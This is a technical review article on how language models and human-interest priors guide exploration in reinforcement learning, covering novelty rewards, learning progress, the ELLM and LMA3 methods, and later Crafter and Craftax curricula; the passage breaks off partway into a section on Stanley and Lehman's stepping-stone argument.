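# Human-interest priors in language-model-guided exploration

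## Exploring without a reward, and why novelty is not enough

A human-interest prior is a deliberate bias that makes a reinforcement-learning agent more likely to pursue goals people would call sensible, useful or interesting. In recent work the bias comes from a language model, which learns to predict text written mostly by people. Two methods set the pattern. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces ELLM, in which the language model suggests goals and the agent earns a reward for reaching them. In *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a language model picks out which of many learnable tasks people would find interesting. Both methods address the older problem of what an agent should do when its surroundings provide almost no reward.

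Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

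Learning from reward works well when rewards are frequent and badly when they are sparse, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it finds one. The standard hard case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

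The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward: a reward the learning method generates itself, apart from any score the environment gives. The environment's own score is the extrinsic reward, and the agent trains on a weighted sum of the two,

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. It is also possible to drop the first term and let the agent explore with no outside reward at all, and this works better than one might expect. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents in 54 environments on curiosity alone, meaning that the reward was the agent's error in predicting the result of its own action. Their best-performing variant ended with a higher game score than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the score played no part in training. In Breakout, for instance, knocking out bricks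 leaves ever more complicated patterns, so an agent that seeks out surprises collects points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suspect that game designers deserve some of the credit, since they are good at laying out a path that curiosity will follow. If so, a good deal of human interest was already sitting in the environment before anyone tried to put it in the agent.

### Two measures of novelty

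Two novelty rewards matter for what follows, because Du and colleagues later used both as baselines for ELLM.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of the first of those two 2018 papers, uses a pair of neural networks. The target network gets random weights and never changes. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on whatever the agent has seen, and its job is to reproduce the target's output. The intrinsic reward is the error that remains:

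$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The prediction error is small in places the agent has visited often, because the predictor has been trained on them, and large in new places. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent reached a mean score of 8,152, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for the average human player. On Pitfall!, another of the six hard games tested, it found no positive reward.

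Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, measure novelty by distance instead. Their method, APT (Active Pre-Training), learns an encoder that compresses each image into a short vector $z$, so that two slightly shifted or recoloured copies of one image land close together and different images land apart. For each new state, APT finds the $k$ nearest neighbours among a sample of states from the agent's past and pays

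$$r^{i} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z - z^{(j)} \rVert\Big)$$

If the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the reward is $\log 3$, about 1.1. In a crowded region with a mean distance of 0.1, the reward falls to about 0.1. An agent that maximises this reward spreads its visits widely across states. Liu and Abbeel let agents explore this way for a long period, 5 million steps in one set of experiments, before switching on the task reward. This pretraining helped most on control tasks that are extremely hard to learn from scratch.

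Neither formula includes a measure of usefulness. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull, or getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues guess that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a novelty bonus.

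### The noisy television

The best-known failure of novelty rewards is a thought experiment. An agent earns reward for errors in predicting what it will see next, and its environment contains a television showing static. Static is unpredictable, so the error never shrinks, and the agent earns the most reward by standing in front of the screen.

Prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks with experience. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, which experience cannot remove. An exploration bonus should reward only epistemic uncertainty, but one based on plain prediction error rewards both.

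Randomness in the game itself can also trap an agent. When Burda and colleagues tested a bonus that rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, their agent in Montezuma's Revenge ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether one more step will take it across. The agent averaged 400 points. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that adding a noise source to a grid world greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent with a prediction-error reward.

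RND seems to escape distraction by noise only partly, even though its target is a fixed function that always gives the same answer for the same input. In the 3D maze of *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent can choose to watch television at any moment, RND's highest intrinsic rewards still came from the television. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noise as an agent that trained to reach a given goal. This is probably because every frame of static is new to the predictor. It is less clear how much this hurts performance, since in the same experiment the noise cut the RND agent's success rate by about 11%, not much more than the other agent's 8% or so. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration around such noise an open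 problem.

Even if this problem were completely solved, there would still be plenty of useless novelty that is perfectly predictable once seen. Du and colleagues give the example of unique furniture arrangements in a household, which an agent could keep listing almost forever.

### Learning progress

One response is to look for improvement instead of surprise. Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, can be used to choose tasks that are neither mastered nor too hard to learn. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) developed a reliable way to measure it in Minecraft, where their agent had to obtain one of 107 items on command.

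Raw success rates are noisy, so they smooth them twice. The fast average, $p_{\text{fast}}$, is a moving average of measured success that gives recent results more weight. The slow average, $p_{\text{slow}}$, is a moving average of $p_{\text{fast}}$ and therefore lags behind it. Learning progress is the gap:

$$LP = \lvert p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}} \rvert$$

Suppose an agent has always failed at some task, so both averages are 0. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume each average moves halfway to its newest input at every check. The agent then learns the task and succeeds 80% of the time until the fifth check, when it has lost the skill.

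| Check | Measured success | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 5 | 5% | 40% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

By the fourth check the value has halved, although the agent succeeds as often as before, because its success rate has stopped changing. At the fifth it rises again because the measure uses an absolute value, so a declining skill counts as much as an improving one and training returns to it. Tasks the agent never manages score 0, as do tasks it always manages. Over many trials a coin flip also scores close to 0, since both averages settle near 50%, so the measure resists noise better than prediction error does. A rule like "train on whatever succeeds about half the time" would keep selecting the coin flip.

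Kanitscheider and colleagues then magnify the measure for tasks with low success rates and spend 90% of the sampling on roughly the top fifth of tasks. When tasks were picked uniformly at random, the agent learned 17 of the 107 items. A bonus for obtaining items it had not yet held in the episode raised that to 43, and dropping already-learned items from the bonus raised it to about 70. The learning-progress curriculum added about a dozen more, for a total of 82. Each of these figures comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. With a variant of the curriculum that tracked only improvements, the agent learned 79 items but went through cycles of forgetting and relearning.

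The formula does not depend on what a task is for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps learning to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations and makes real progress each time.

### Crafter

Much of the evidence on human-interest priors comes from Crafter, a small, fast, two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). Each episode generates a new map of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent has 17 actions and sees only its immediate surroundings. It must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and it must deal with zombies and skeletons.

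An agent progresses in Crafter by unlocking 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, saplings and water, and six are for making a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron. Four are for placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant. The other five are for eating a cow, eating a grown plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleep. In the standard game, the agent gets +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, +0.1 for each health point it gains, and −0.1 for each one it loses.

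Some achievements, such as drinking or collecting a sapling, are available from the start. Others depend on earlier ones. The agent needs wood to make a table, then more wood and a nearby table to make a wood pickaxe. With that pickaxe it can collect stone, which it uses to make a furnace and better tools. With a table and furnace nearby and wood, coal and iron in hand, it can make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can collect a diamond. Hafner measured how often three kinds of player reached each stage. The RND agent had a million steps and no extrinsic reward, while the human experts had instructions and several hours of practice.

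| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

Novelty helps with the first steps of the chain but hardly at all by the time stone appears. A longer run might have gone further, so these numbers show how slow novelty is in Crafter but not where it would stop. Unlike the agent, the human players already knew before they started that a pickaxe is for digging.

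### What people bring to a game they have never seen

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much that kind of knowledge helps players by preventing them from using it. They built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, and gave players no instructions beyond the controls and a request to finish quickly. Then they redrew the graphics so that familiar objects were hard to recognize, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

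The original game took players 1.8 minutes on average. With every object replaced by a plain coloured block, it took 4.3 minutes. Nearly everyone in the original went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did with the blocks, which suggests that players had been inferring the goal from how the objects looked. Swapping the meanings, with coins and ice cream where the dangers were, slowed players more than removing them did, to 6.1 minutes. When Dubey and colleagues covered the platforms with decoy blocks, so that nothing stood out as an object, the time rose to 7.7 minutes. When they masked all of these visual cues at once, players needed 20 minutes and died about 40 times, and their paths looked close to random. Many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep them playing.

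Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent with a curiosity reward, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the algorithms of the time. Hiding what objects meant, which things were objects, or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to how long the agent took, because it had no such knowledge to lose. It did need nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network, a standard design for images, has an assumption of visual similarity built in. The averages cover only successful runs, which slightly favors the agent, but it still needed far more steps than people did. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with altered ones, while the agent needed around 4 million for each version.

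Du and colleagues cite this study as a reason for ELLM, and it supports them, with a qualification. A language model can plausibly pass on knowledge such as "keys open doors", and people took more than twice as long without it. The decoy version hid those meanings too, and losing the sense of what counts as an object added a further 3.4 minutes. A text model's suggestions don't obviously supply that sense of what an object is.

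The same paper describes a case where prior knowledge hurt. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot and a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space. All thirty players assumed the princess was the goal, walked straight to her and ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Every method above has a bias of some kind. The RND agent's preference for playing with skulls, which OpenAI did not intend, and the preference for watching static are both side effects of the reward formula, and researchers treat them as defects to repair. A human-interest prior is a deliberate bias. Its designers want the agent to pass over the empty space and walk toward the princess, because that is where the reward is in most environments. The question is how many useful goals the agent never tries as a result.

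## The case for common sense as a filter on goals

Du and colleagues designed ELLM for an agent that explores a world before anyone gives it a task. The exploration is worthwhile only if the agent practises something that proves useful for the later task, which has its own reward. They argue that a good intrinsic reward is easier to learn from than the task's reward, and that behaviour which earns it should also tend to earn the task's reward later. Novelty can meet the first condition, but in a large world it mostly fails the second, because most of the new things an agent can do are irrelevant to any task a person would set.

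"Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models" proposes that agents practise goals that are diverse, sensible and fitted to the situation. Diversity raises the chance that one of the goals resembles the eventual task. Sensible goals include chopping a tree or drinking water, but not drinking a tree or walking into lava. To fit the situation, chopping a tree, for instance, is a goal only while a tree is in view.

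The word "sensible" covers two things in those examples. Drinking a tree is impossible, so ruling it out takes knowledge of how the world works. Walking into lava is possible but nobody wants it done, so ruling it out takes knowledge of what people want. This distinction matters for reading the results because Crafter mostly tests the first kind of knowledge and Housekeep, ELLM's other environment, tests the second.

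Before ELLM, designers of goal-seeking agents usually wrote the list of possible goals by hand, along with a test for whether the agent had reached each one. With a language model, the list can include any goal that can be described in a sentence.

### From caption to reward

ELLM runs the same loop at every step of training:

1. A captioner turns what the agent currently sees into text. In Crafter it reads the visible objects, the inventory and the agent's health straight from the simulator and fills in a template.
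2. ELLM puts this caption into a prompt. The prompt lists the verbs the agent can use but not the objects, shows two example scenes with suitable suggestions, and asks what the player should do.
3. The language model, acting as the goal generator, writes several short suggestions.
4. ELLM deletes any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
5. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes the action. In Crafter this caption is simply the action's name, such as "eat cow".
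6. A separate network, SentenceBERT, converts the caption and each remaining goal into a vector. ELLM takes the cosine of the angle between the caption's vector and each goal's vector, which is 1 for identical phrases and lower for unrelated ones.
7. If the best match exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

In symbols, with $c_t$ for the caption of the agent's action, $g_t^1, \dots, g_t^k$ for the $k$ goals on the list, $E$ for the encoder and $T$ for the threshold:

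$$r_t = \begin{cases} \Delta_t^{\max} & \text{if } \Delta_t^{\max} > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where} \quad \Delta_t^{\max} = \max_{i=1,\dots,k} \frac{E(c_t)\cdot E(g_t^i)}{\lVert E(c_t)\rVert\,\lVert E(g_t^i)\rVert}$$

For example, an agent is standing in front of a tree, with grass and a cow in view and a sapling in its inventory. The language model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "place plant". ELLM drops "place plant" because the agent has already planted a sapling in this episode. The agent then chops the tree. The caption for this action, "chop tree", has a similarity of 1 to the identical goal and perhaps 0.3 to "attack cow". The larger value exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the agent earns a reward of 1. If it had tried "eat tree" instead, the caption might have scored 0.7 against "chop tree", and the reward would have been 0. The threshold and the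 similarity values below 1 are invented for illustration.

Once an agent has achieved a goal such as "chop tree", ELLM stops rewarding it for that goal until the episode ends. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agents kept repeating a few easy goals. ELLM therefore still relies on a kind of novelty, but the language model changes what counts as new.

The agent receives the image and the caption, and in one version also the list of goals. The list made no significant difference during pretraining, perhaps because the agent could infer the goals from the scene.

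At 0.02 seconds per query, querying a language model at every step of a five-million-step run would add 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues stored the answers and reused them whenever the same caption reappeared, so by the end of the project their runs needed almost no new queries.

### What ELLM achieved in Crafter

Standard Crafter has one all-purpose action, which makes the agent drink when it faces water and attack when it faces a zombie. Du and colleagues replaced it with explicit verb-object pairs, bringing the number of actions to 260, many of them nonsensical, such as eating a zombie or drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to beat and reduced the materials needed to build tables, which had little effect on how the methods ranked. The agents then trained on suggestions from OpenAI's Codex model, with no reward from the game and five runs per method.

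ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents trained on the novelty rewards RND and APT unlocked fewer than 3. An oracle rewarded only for goals on the game's true list reached about 9.

Another baseline isolates the effect of common sense. Like the oracle, this agent earned a reward the first time it achieved each goal in an episode, but its list also included the nonsensical goals, so it was rewarded for "drinking" a tree as long as it stood in front of one. It also stayed below 3 achievements. Since the main difference between it and the oracle is the filter, a perfect filter added roughly 6 achievements, and Codex provided about half of that gain.

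The size of that gap depends on the experimental setup, though. Crafter's original controls already included much of this common sense, and Du and colleagues removed it so that the language model would have to supply it. That's a fair test of whether the model has the knowledge, but the same knowledge would help less in a game whose controls already include it.

Du and colleagues also sorted the suggestions by quality for their main prompt, whose examples contain seven goals, and for a second prompt with two example goals and a list of instructions.

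| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ("chop tree") | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense ("mine grass") | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation (a table without wood) | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter ("place lava") | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

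With the main prompt, about a third of the goals that earned a reward went against common sense, twice their share among the suggestions. These goals earn rewards because the similarity score only compares the agent's action with the suggestion and doesn't check whether the suggestion makes sense. If the language model suggests "mine grass" and the agent tries it in front of some grass, the two phrases are identical and the agent gets the full reward, although grass has nothing in it to mine. An agent can also earn a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, because an attempt in front of the right object is enough.

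Goals that don't fit the situation mostly drop out at this stage, because the agent can't attempt to drink water where there is none. Removing those and the impossible goals would by itself raise the share of senseless goals only from 16.4% to about 20%. The rest of the increase is probably because senseless goals are easier to achieve. Attacking a plant takes one action, while a sensible goal like making a sword requires wood and a table.

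With the second prompt, agents did about as well in pretraining, even though only a third of its suggestions were good and more than half of the rewarded goals were senseless. This makes it harder to argue that the filter helps because it is accurate. A likely explanation is that the agent is rewarded for each senseless goal at most once per episode, so it moves on and still pursues the good goals. If so, the filter can let through many senseless goals, provided it also suggests the good ones.

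The same result also suggests that the agents did not depend on a person naming sensible actions for them in advance, since they managed without most of that help. This was a concern because the main prompt's examples include six of the ten kinds of sensible action that earned rewards under that prompt.

### Tasks after pretraining

Du and colleagues then tested whether the pretraining helped on seven tasks: placing a table, attacking a cow, making a wood sword, mining stone, chopping four trees in a row, collecting water and then cutting grass, and planting two saplings in a row. Simply continuing to train the pretrained agents worked badly for every method. Early on, the agents often lost skills they had learned, including moving around, probably because rewards had become much rarer.

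Training a new agent from scratch worked better, with the pretrained agent choosing half of the actions that would otherwise have been random. With this setup, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. The version that took goals as input did best on average, but it also received the sequence of subgoals for each task, which gave it an advantage. Mining stone was so hard that every method failed until the researchers added rewards for the intermediate steps.

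Results differed a lot between tasks and runs. ELLM agents usually learned to place tables and attack cows during pretraining, and they learned those tasks reliably afterwards. They usually did not learn to make wood swords during pretraining, so success on that task depended on how soon each new agent happened to make one.

These results used a captioner with direct access to the simulator. To test imperfect captions, Du and colleagues trained a captioner for the agent's actions on 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Because people write things like "You built a sword out of wood", the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. The reward then missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed cutting grass every time, because people's captions mentioned the sapling that comes out of the grass, not the cutting. The agent also received rewards for things it had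 not done, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone".

With the learned captioner, performance across three runs fell more for ELLM than for the other methods, but remained fairly good. Du and colleagues call the method robust to imperfect captions, which seems a little generous because the captioner still took the inventory and the list of nearby objects from the simulator.

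### Housekeep and the opinions of a crowd

Housekeep is a simulated house in which a robot must put misplaced objects where they belong without being told where that is. Its creators determined the correct places by asking a crowd of people. Du and colleagues used four one-room scenes, each with five misplaced objects, such as a vase, a lamp or herring fillets. Unlike in Crafter, the actions are low-level: move forward, turn, look up or down, pick up, and put down.

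Here ELLM prompts an InstructGPT model (text-davinci-002) with a yes-or-no question for every pair of object and storage place the agent has seen, asking whether the object belongs in that place. It accepts the pair as a goal if "yes" is more probable than "no". The agent earns one reward for picking up an object that is not in an accepted place and another for putting it down in one.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
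|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements the model accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong placements the model rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

The model was better at ruling places out than at recognizing the right ones. Each object has only a few right places, so every false negative, a useful goal that the prior rejects, removes a large share of that object's useful goals. Some of the supposed errors look like reasonable disagreement, such as when the model labeled the living-room table a right place for the vase and the crowd did not.

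ELLM agents placed more objects correctly during pretraining than the novelty baselines in three of the four tasks. Their success was much higher in the first two tasks, where the language model's answers were also more accurate. With only four tasks, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the quality of the suggestions matters when few goals are correct. In Crafter, where an agent has many good goals to choose from, quality seemed to matter less.

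An agent succeeds in Housekeep by putting objects where most people think they belong, so a model of ordinary opinion was almost certain to help. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an environment where sensible exploration would be useful. The results are good evidence that a 2022 language model captured ordinary opinion well enough to speed up learning, but they give no evidence about environments where the valuable actions are ones most people would not think of.

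Du and colleagues expect ELLM to help most where many behaviours are possible but very few are useful. They expect it to help less where common sense is irrelevant or where the behaviour is hard to describe in words, as with fine movements of a robot hand. Gaps in the language model's knowledge can also permanently prevent the agent from learning a skill. In Crafter, for example, the model never suggested making a wood pickaxe. They propose remedies such as adding a novelty reward and prompting the model with what the agent has achieved so far.

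### Goals that people hand down

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues make a more ambitious argument for the same kind of prior. Cédric Colas also co-wrote the ELLM paper. They begin by observing that people spend most of their time on goals with no survival value, such as watching films or taking photographs, and pick up most of their goals from others. We clap to encourage someone, try to finish college, or learn the piano because others do. People pass on much of this through language, directly in advice and books, and indirectly because words mark out the categories that people in a culture find worth naming.

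If that is right, an agent that learns alone is unlikely to arrive at goals people care about. It needs a substitute for culture. Today's learning agents require far too many attempts for a person to supervise them, so Colas and colleagues use a language model as what they call a crude model of human interests and common sense.

This goes further than the argument for ELLM, in which the language model mainly saves an agent from wasting time. Colas and colleagues argue that the agent would not otherwise form the goals. Their argument is persuasive for a goal like tidying the kitchen, because no physical property separates a tidy kitchen from an untidy one, and only someone who has lived among people would make the distinction.

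They also criticize ELLM because its agent can earn a reward only for behaviour that the captioner can describe, so the captioner, not the language model, limits what the agent can aim for. Whoever builds the captioner has to know in advance roughly what the agent might do. ELLM also judges each goal from a single step. It could not reward an agent for bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher, because no single step shows that all of this has happened.

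Their own agent, LMA3, is "autotelic", meaning that it sets its own goals. It uses a language model (an early version of ChatGPT) in three roles. After each episode, the model describes up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to. The model also receives the last episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, and combines two to four of those goals into a more ambitious one. In its third role, the model judges whether the agent achieved each goal, and that judgment serves as the reward.

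The test took place in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent got 25 actions per episode and no list of goals. Over 10,000 episodes it collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, ranging from the plain "slice a yellow potato" to "waste food". Many must be rewordings of one another, since "grab" and "pick up" count separately.

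To check whether the agent also learned things people would want, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals of their own, mostly simple ones like slicing or frying each ingredient. The agent's memory contained action sequences for 98% of them. Most of this result probably doesn't support the cultural argument, because a version of the agent without the goal generator also reached 98%. On this list, the language model's suggestions made no difference, and its descriptions of what the agent had already done were enough. The goal generator raised the variety of goals only slightly, and its more complex proposals were nearly all recipes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen environment.

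When a person rewrote the eleven examples in the prompt for describing achievements, the variety of goals the agent collected rose much more than it did with the goal generator. With examples like "find out whether the keyholder has something on it" in place of "roast a white onion", the goals also became more abstract.

LMA3 has its own limitations. In a comparison with human judgement on 100 episodes, the language model missed 9% of real successes and counted 9% of failures as successes. The experiments took 550,000 calls to the model, which cost about $4,400. The kitchen was identical in every episode, and the agent memorized the shortest sequence of actions for each goal. Colas and colleagues say they were not studying generalization.

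### Goal generators since 2023

Codex, text-davinci-002 and the first ChatGPT are now several generations old. The most direct comparison with a stronger model comes from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 as its goal generator in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained for 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, a much faster reimplementation of Crafter. They compared ELLM with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm used as the baseline; AdaRefiner, which uses feedback from the agent to improve the prompts; and SGRL, their own method. The score is a geometric mean over the 22 achievements, which gives extra weight to the rare ones.

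| Method | Score | Reward per episode | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | – |
| SGRL | 33.8% | 13.0 | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 12.3 | 30 |
| ELLM with DeepSeek-V3 | 28.4% | 12.2 | 90 |
| PPO alone | 24.8% | 11.9 | 13,530 |

ELLM's lead over plain PPO is small and within the variation between runs. Part of the reason must be that PPO learns from the game's own reward, which covers every achievement, whereas the methods ELLM was originally compared with learned only from novelty. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, but PPO takes about 150 steps in the time ELLM takes for one (last column). The rerun also queried the language model only once every 200 steps to save money, so ELLM might have done better, but run more slowly, with more frequent queries.

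SGRL avoids most of the queries by having a language model write a program. DeepSeek-R1 writes a Python function that reads a description of the scene and returns three goals with priorities, and a language model revises the priorities every 2 million steps. DeepSeek-V3 also decides which of the 17 actions are relevant to each goal, and SGRL blocks the rest. SGRL agents collected their first diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and no other method in the comparison collected one within 5 million. However, the prompt used to generate the program lists all 22 achievements and the rules for making each tool, and ELLM was given neither in its original test, so some of the gain comes from telling the language model what the game rewards.

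Qi and colleagues also varied how strictly the agent had to obey the block on certain actions. In the full method, the agent can ignore the block at the start, must obey it fully 40% of the way through training, and can ignore it again from 80% onward. Strict blocking throughout was about as good as the full method at 5 million steps (34.2% against 33.8%). By 10 million steps it had fallen behind (38.5% against 43.9%) and was slightly worse than no blocking (40.0%). Strict blocking seems to help early in training but hold the agent back once it is more skilled.

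A language model can also play the game directly. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a Crafter score of 27.3% for SPRING, a method in which GPT-4 chooses the actions. The rerun of ELLM scored about the same, though SPRING played the original version of the game.

Work from 2026 has moved to the full Craftax, a far larger game with 67 achievements and a series of dungeon floors. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use the language model to generate whole training levels. Their method, DiCode, starts from a level the agent solves at least half the time and shows the language model how the agent is doing. The model describes a new level, then writes it as code, choosing the terrain, starting equipment, enemy strength and goal. A short trial run filters out code that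 crashes. One fifth of training takes place in the ordinary game.

An agent that achieves a level's goal receives a bonus of at least twice its recent average score. Without this bonus, agents ignored the goal and collected the easy rewards available early in Craftax. DiCode agents scored 17% higher than the strongest baseline and sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won.

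Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* that much of this is possible without a language model. They wrote the training program by hand, using the game's recipes, floors and dependencies, and adjusted the difficulty to the agent's progress. After 2 billion steps, their agents averaged a return of 46.7, compared with 41.9 for the same network without a curriculum. The published DiCode results are 45.9 with an 80-billion-parameter language model and 48.6 with a 235-billion-parameter one. None of the methods solved the deepest floors.

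This supports one part of the case for ELLM and weakens another. The gains come from knowing how the game works, and it matters little whether a language model or a programmer supplies that knowledge. But a programmer has to know the game and write that knowledge down for each new environment. Du and colleagues originally proposed ELLM as a way to avoid this work, and the success of a hand-written curriculum for Craftax doesn't remove that advantage. The larger model's lead over the smaller one also suggests that language models are still getting better at supplying the knowledge.

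Zhu and colleagues also describe a sensible rule that backfired. In one variant of DiCode, an agent could practise a skill only after reaching 30% success on each of its prerequisites. In the first runs, the agents never got past 20% at entering the Gnomish Mines, which kept 27 of the 67 achievements out of reach as practice targets. When the researchers shuffled the prerequisites at random, all three runs passed the benchmarks they had set for four deep skills, while no run with the correct prerequisites did. The cutoff was too strict, and the shuffled prerequisites happened to leave more achievements available for practice.

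A gentler way to use the same kind of knowledge comes from Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They combine learning progress with a language model's judgement of what that progress might lead to. Before training starts, the model estimates which of 256 goals in Craftax would help with which others. The priority of goal $m$ is then

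$$S(m) = \lvert LP(m)\rvert^{\rho}\,\big[\,w(m) + \alpha D(m)\,\big]$$

where $w(m)$ is how much the designers care about the goal itself, $D(m)$ adds up how much it should help with other unsolved goals they care about, and the constants $\rho$ and $\alpha$ set how strongly progress and expected benefits count. Suppose the only goal that matters is holding 64 pieces of wood. Progress toward 32 pieces has no value of its own, so $w$ is 0, but the language model has linked it to the target, so $D$ is large and the agent keeps practising it. A second estimate tells the method when a goal the agent has never achieved is probably within reach.

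With a single target, agents using the model's map succeeded 44% of the time at reaching the dungeon, 17% at holding 64 wood and 79% at placing a furnace after about 1.5 billion steps. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%, and agents that practised only the target failed every time. Plain learning progress is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it cannot tell useful side goals from useless ones. It spreads practice evenly over the side goals until the target starts to improve, then moves most of the practice to the target. When the researchers scrambled which goal was which in the model's map, some of the benefit remained, apparently because the scrambled map still happened to favour a real prerequisite in the runs that succeeded.

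When all 256 goals counted equally, the language model's estimates sped up early learning but made little difference by the end. About 94% of the goals that agents achieved with either method were also achieved with the other. Only agents that could use skills they had already learned as ready-made steps showed a lasting gain, with average success of 31.3% against 25.5%. The language model therefore helped most when someone had already decided which goals were worth learning.

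## The case for human interest as a guide to what to learn next

A curriculum aimed at a target, such as 64 pieces of wood, works when somebody has chosen the target and roughly knows what leads to it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that this is rarely true of ambitious goals. They say such goals are reached through stepping stones, which are skills or results of little apparent value that make later, valuable ones reachable. These usually look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what seems closest to it discards them. Stanley and Lehman think people do better when they follow their interest, because people can often tell that something has potential before they know what it will lead to.

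Both later co-wrote the OMNI paper, which uses a language model to make this judgement. But the argument is older than today's language models, and its best-known evidence comes from a website where users breed pictures.

### How an objective can mislead

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The score normally measures closeness to the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a score can be deceptive and keep the search from ever reaching the objective. For example, robots may have to find their way out of a maze where the only route to the exit begins by leading away from it. If the algorithm favours the robots that end up nearest the exit, they collect in a dead end beside it, while a robot that starts along the right route scores poorly and is not copied.

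According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for identifying which changes are steps in the right direction.

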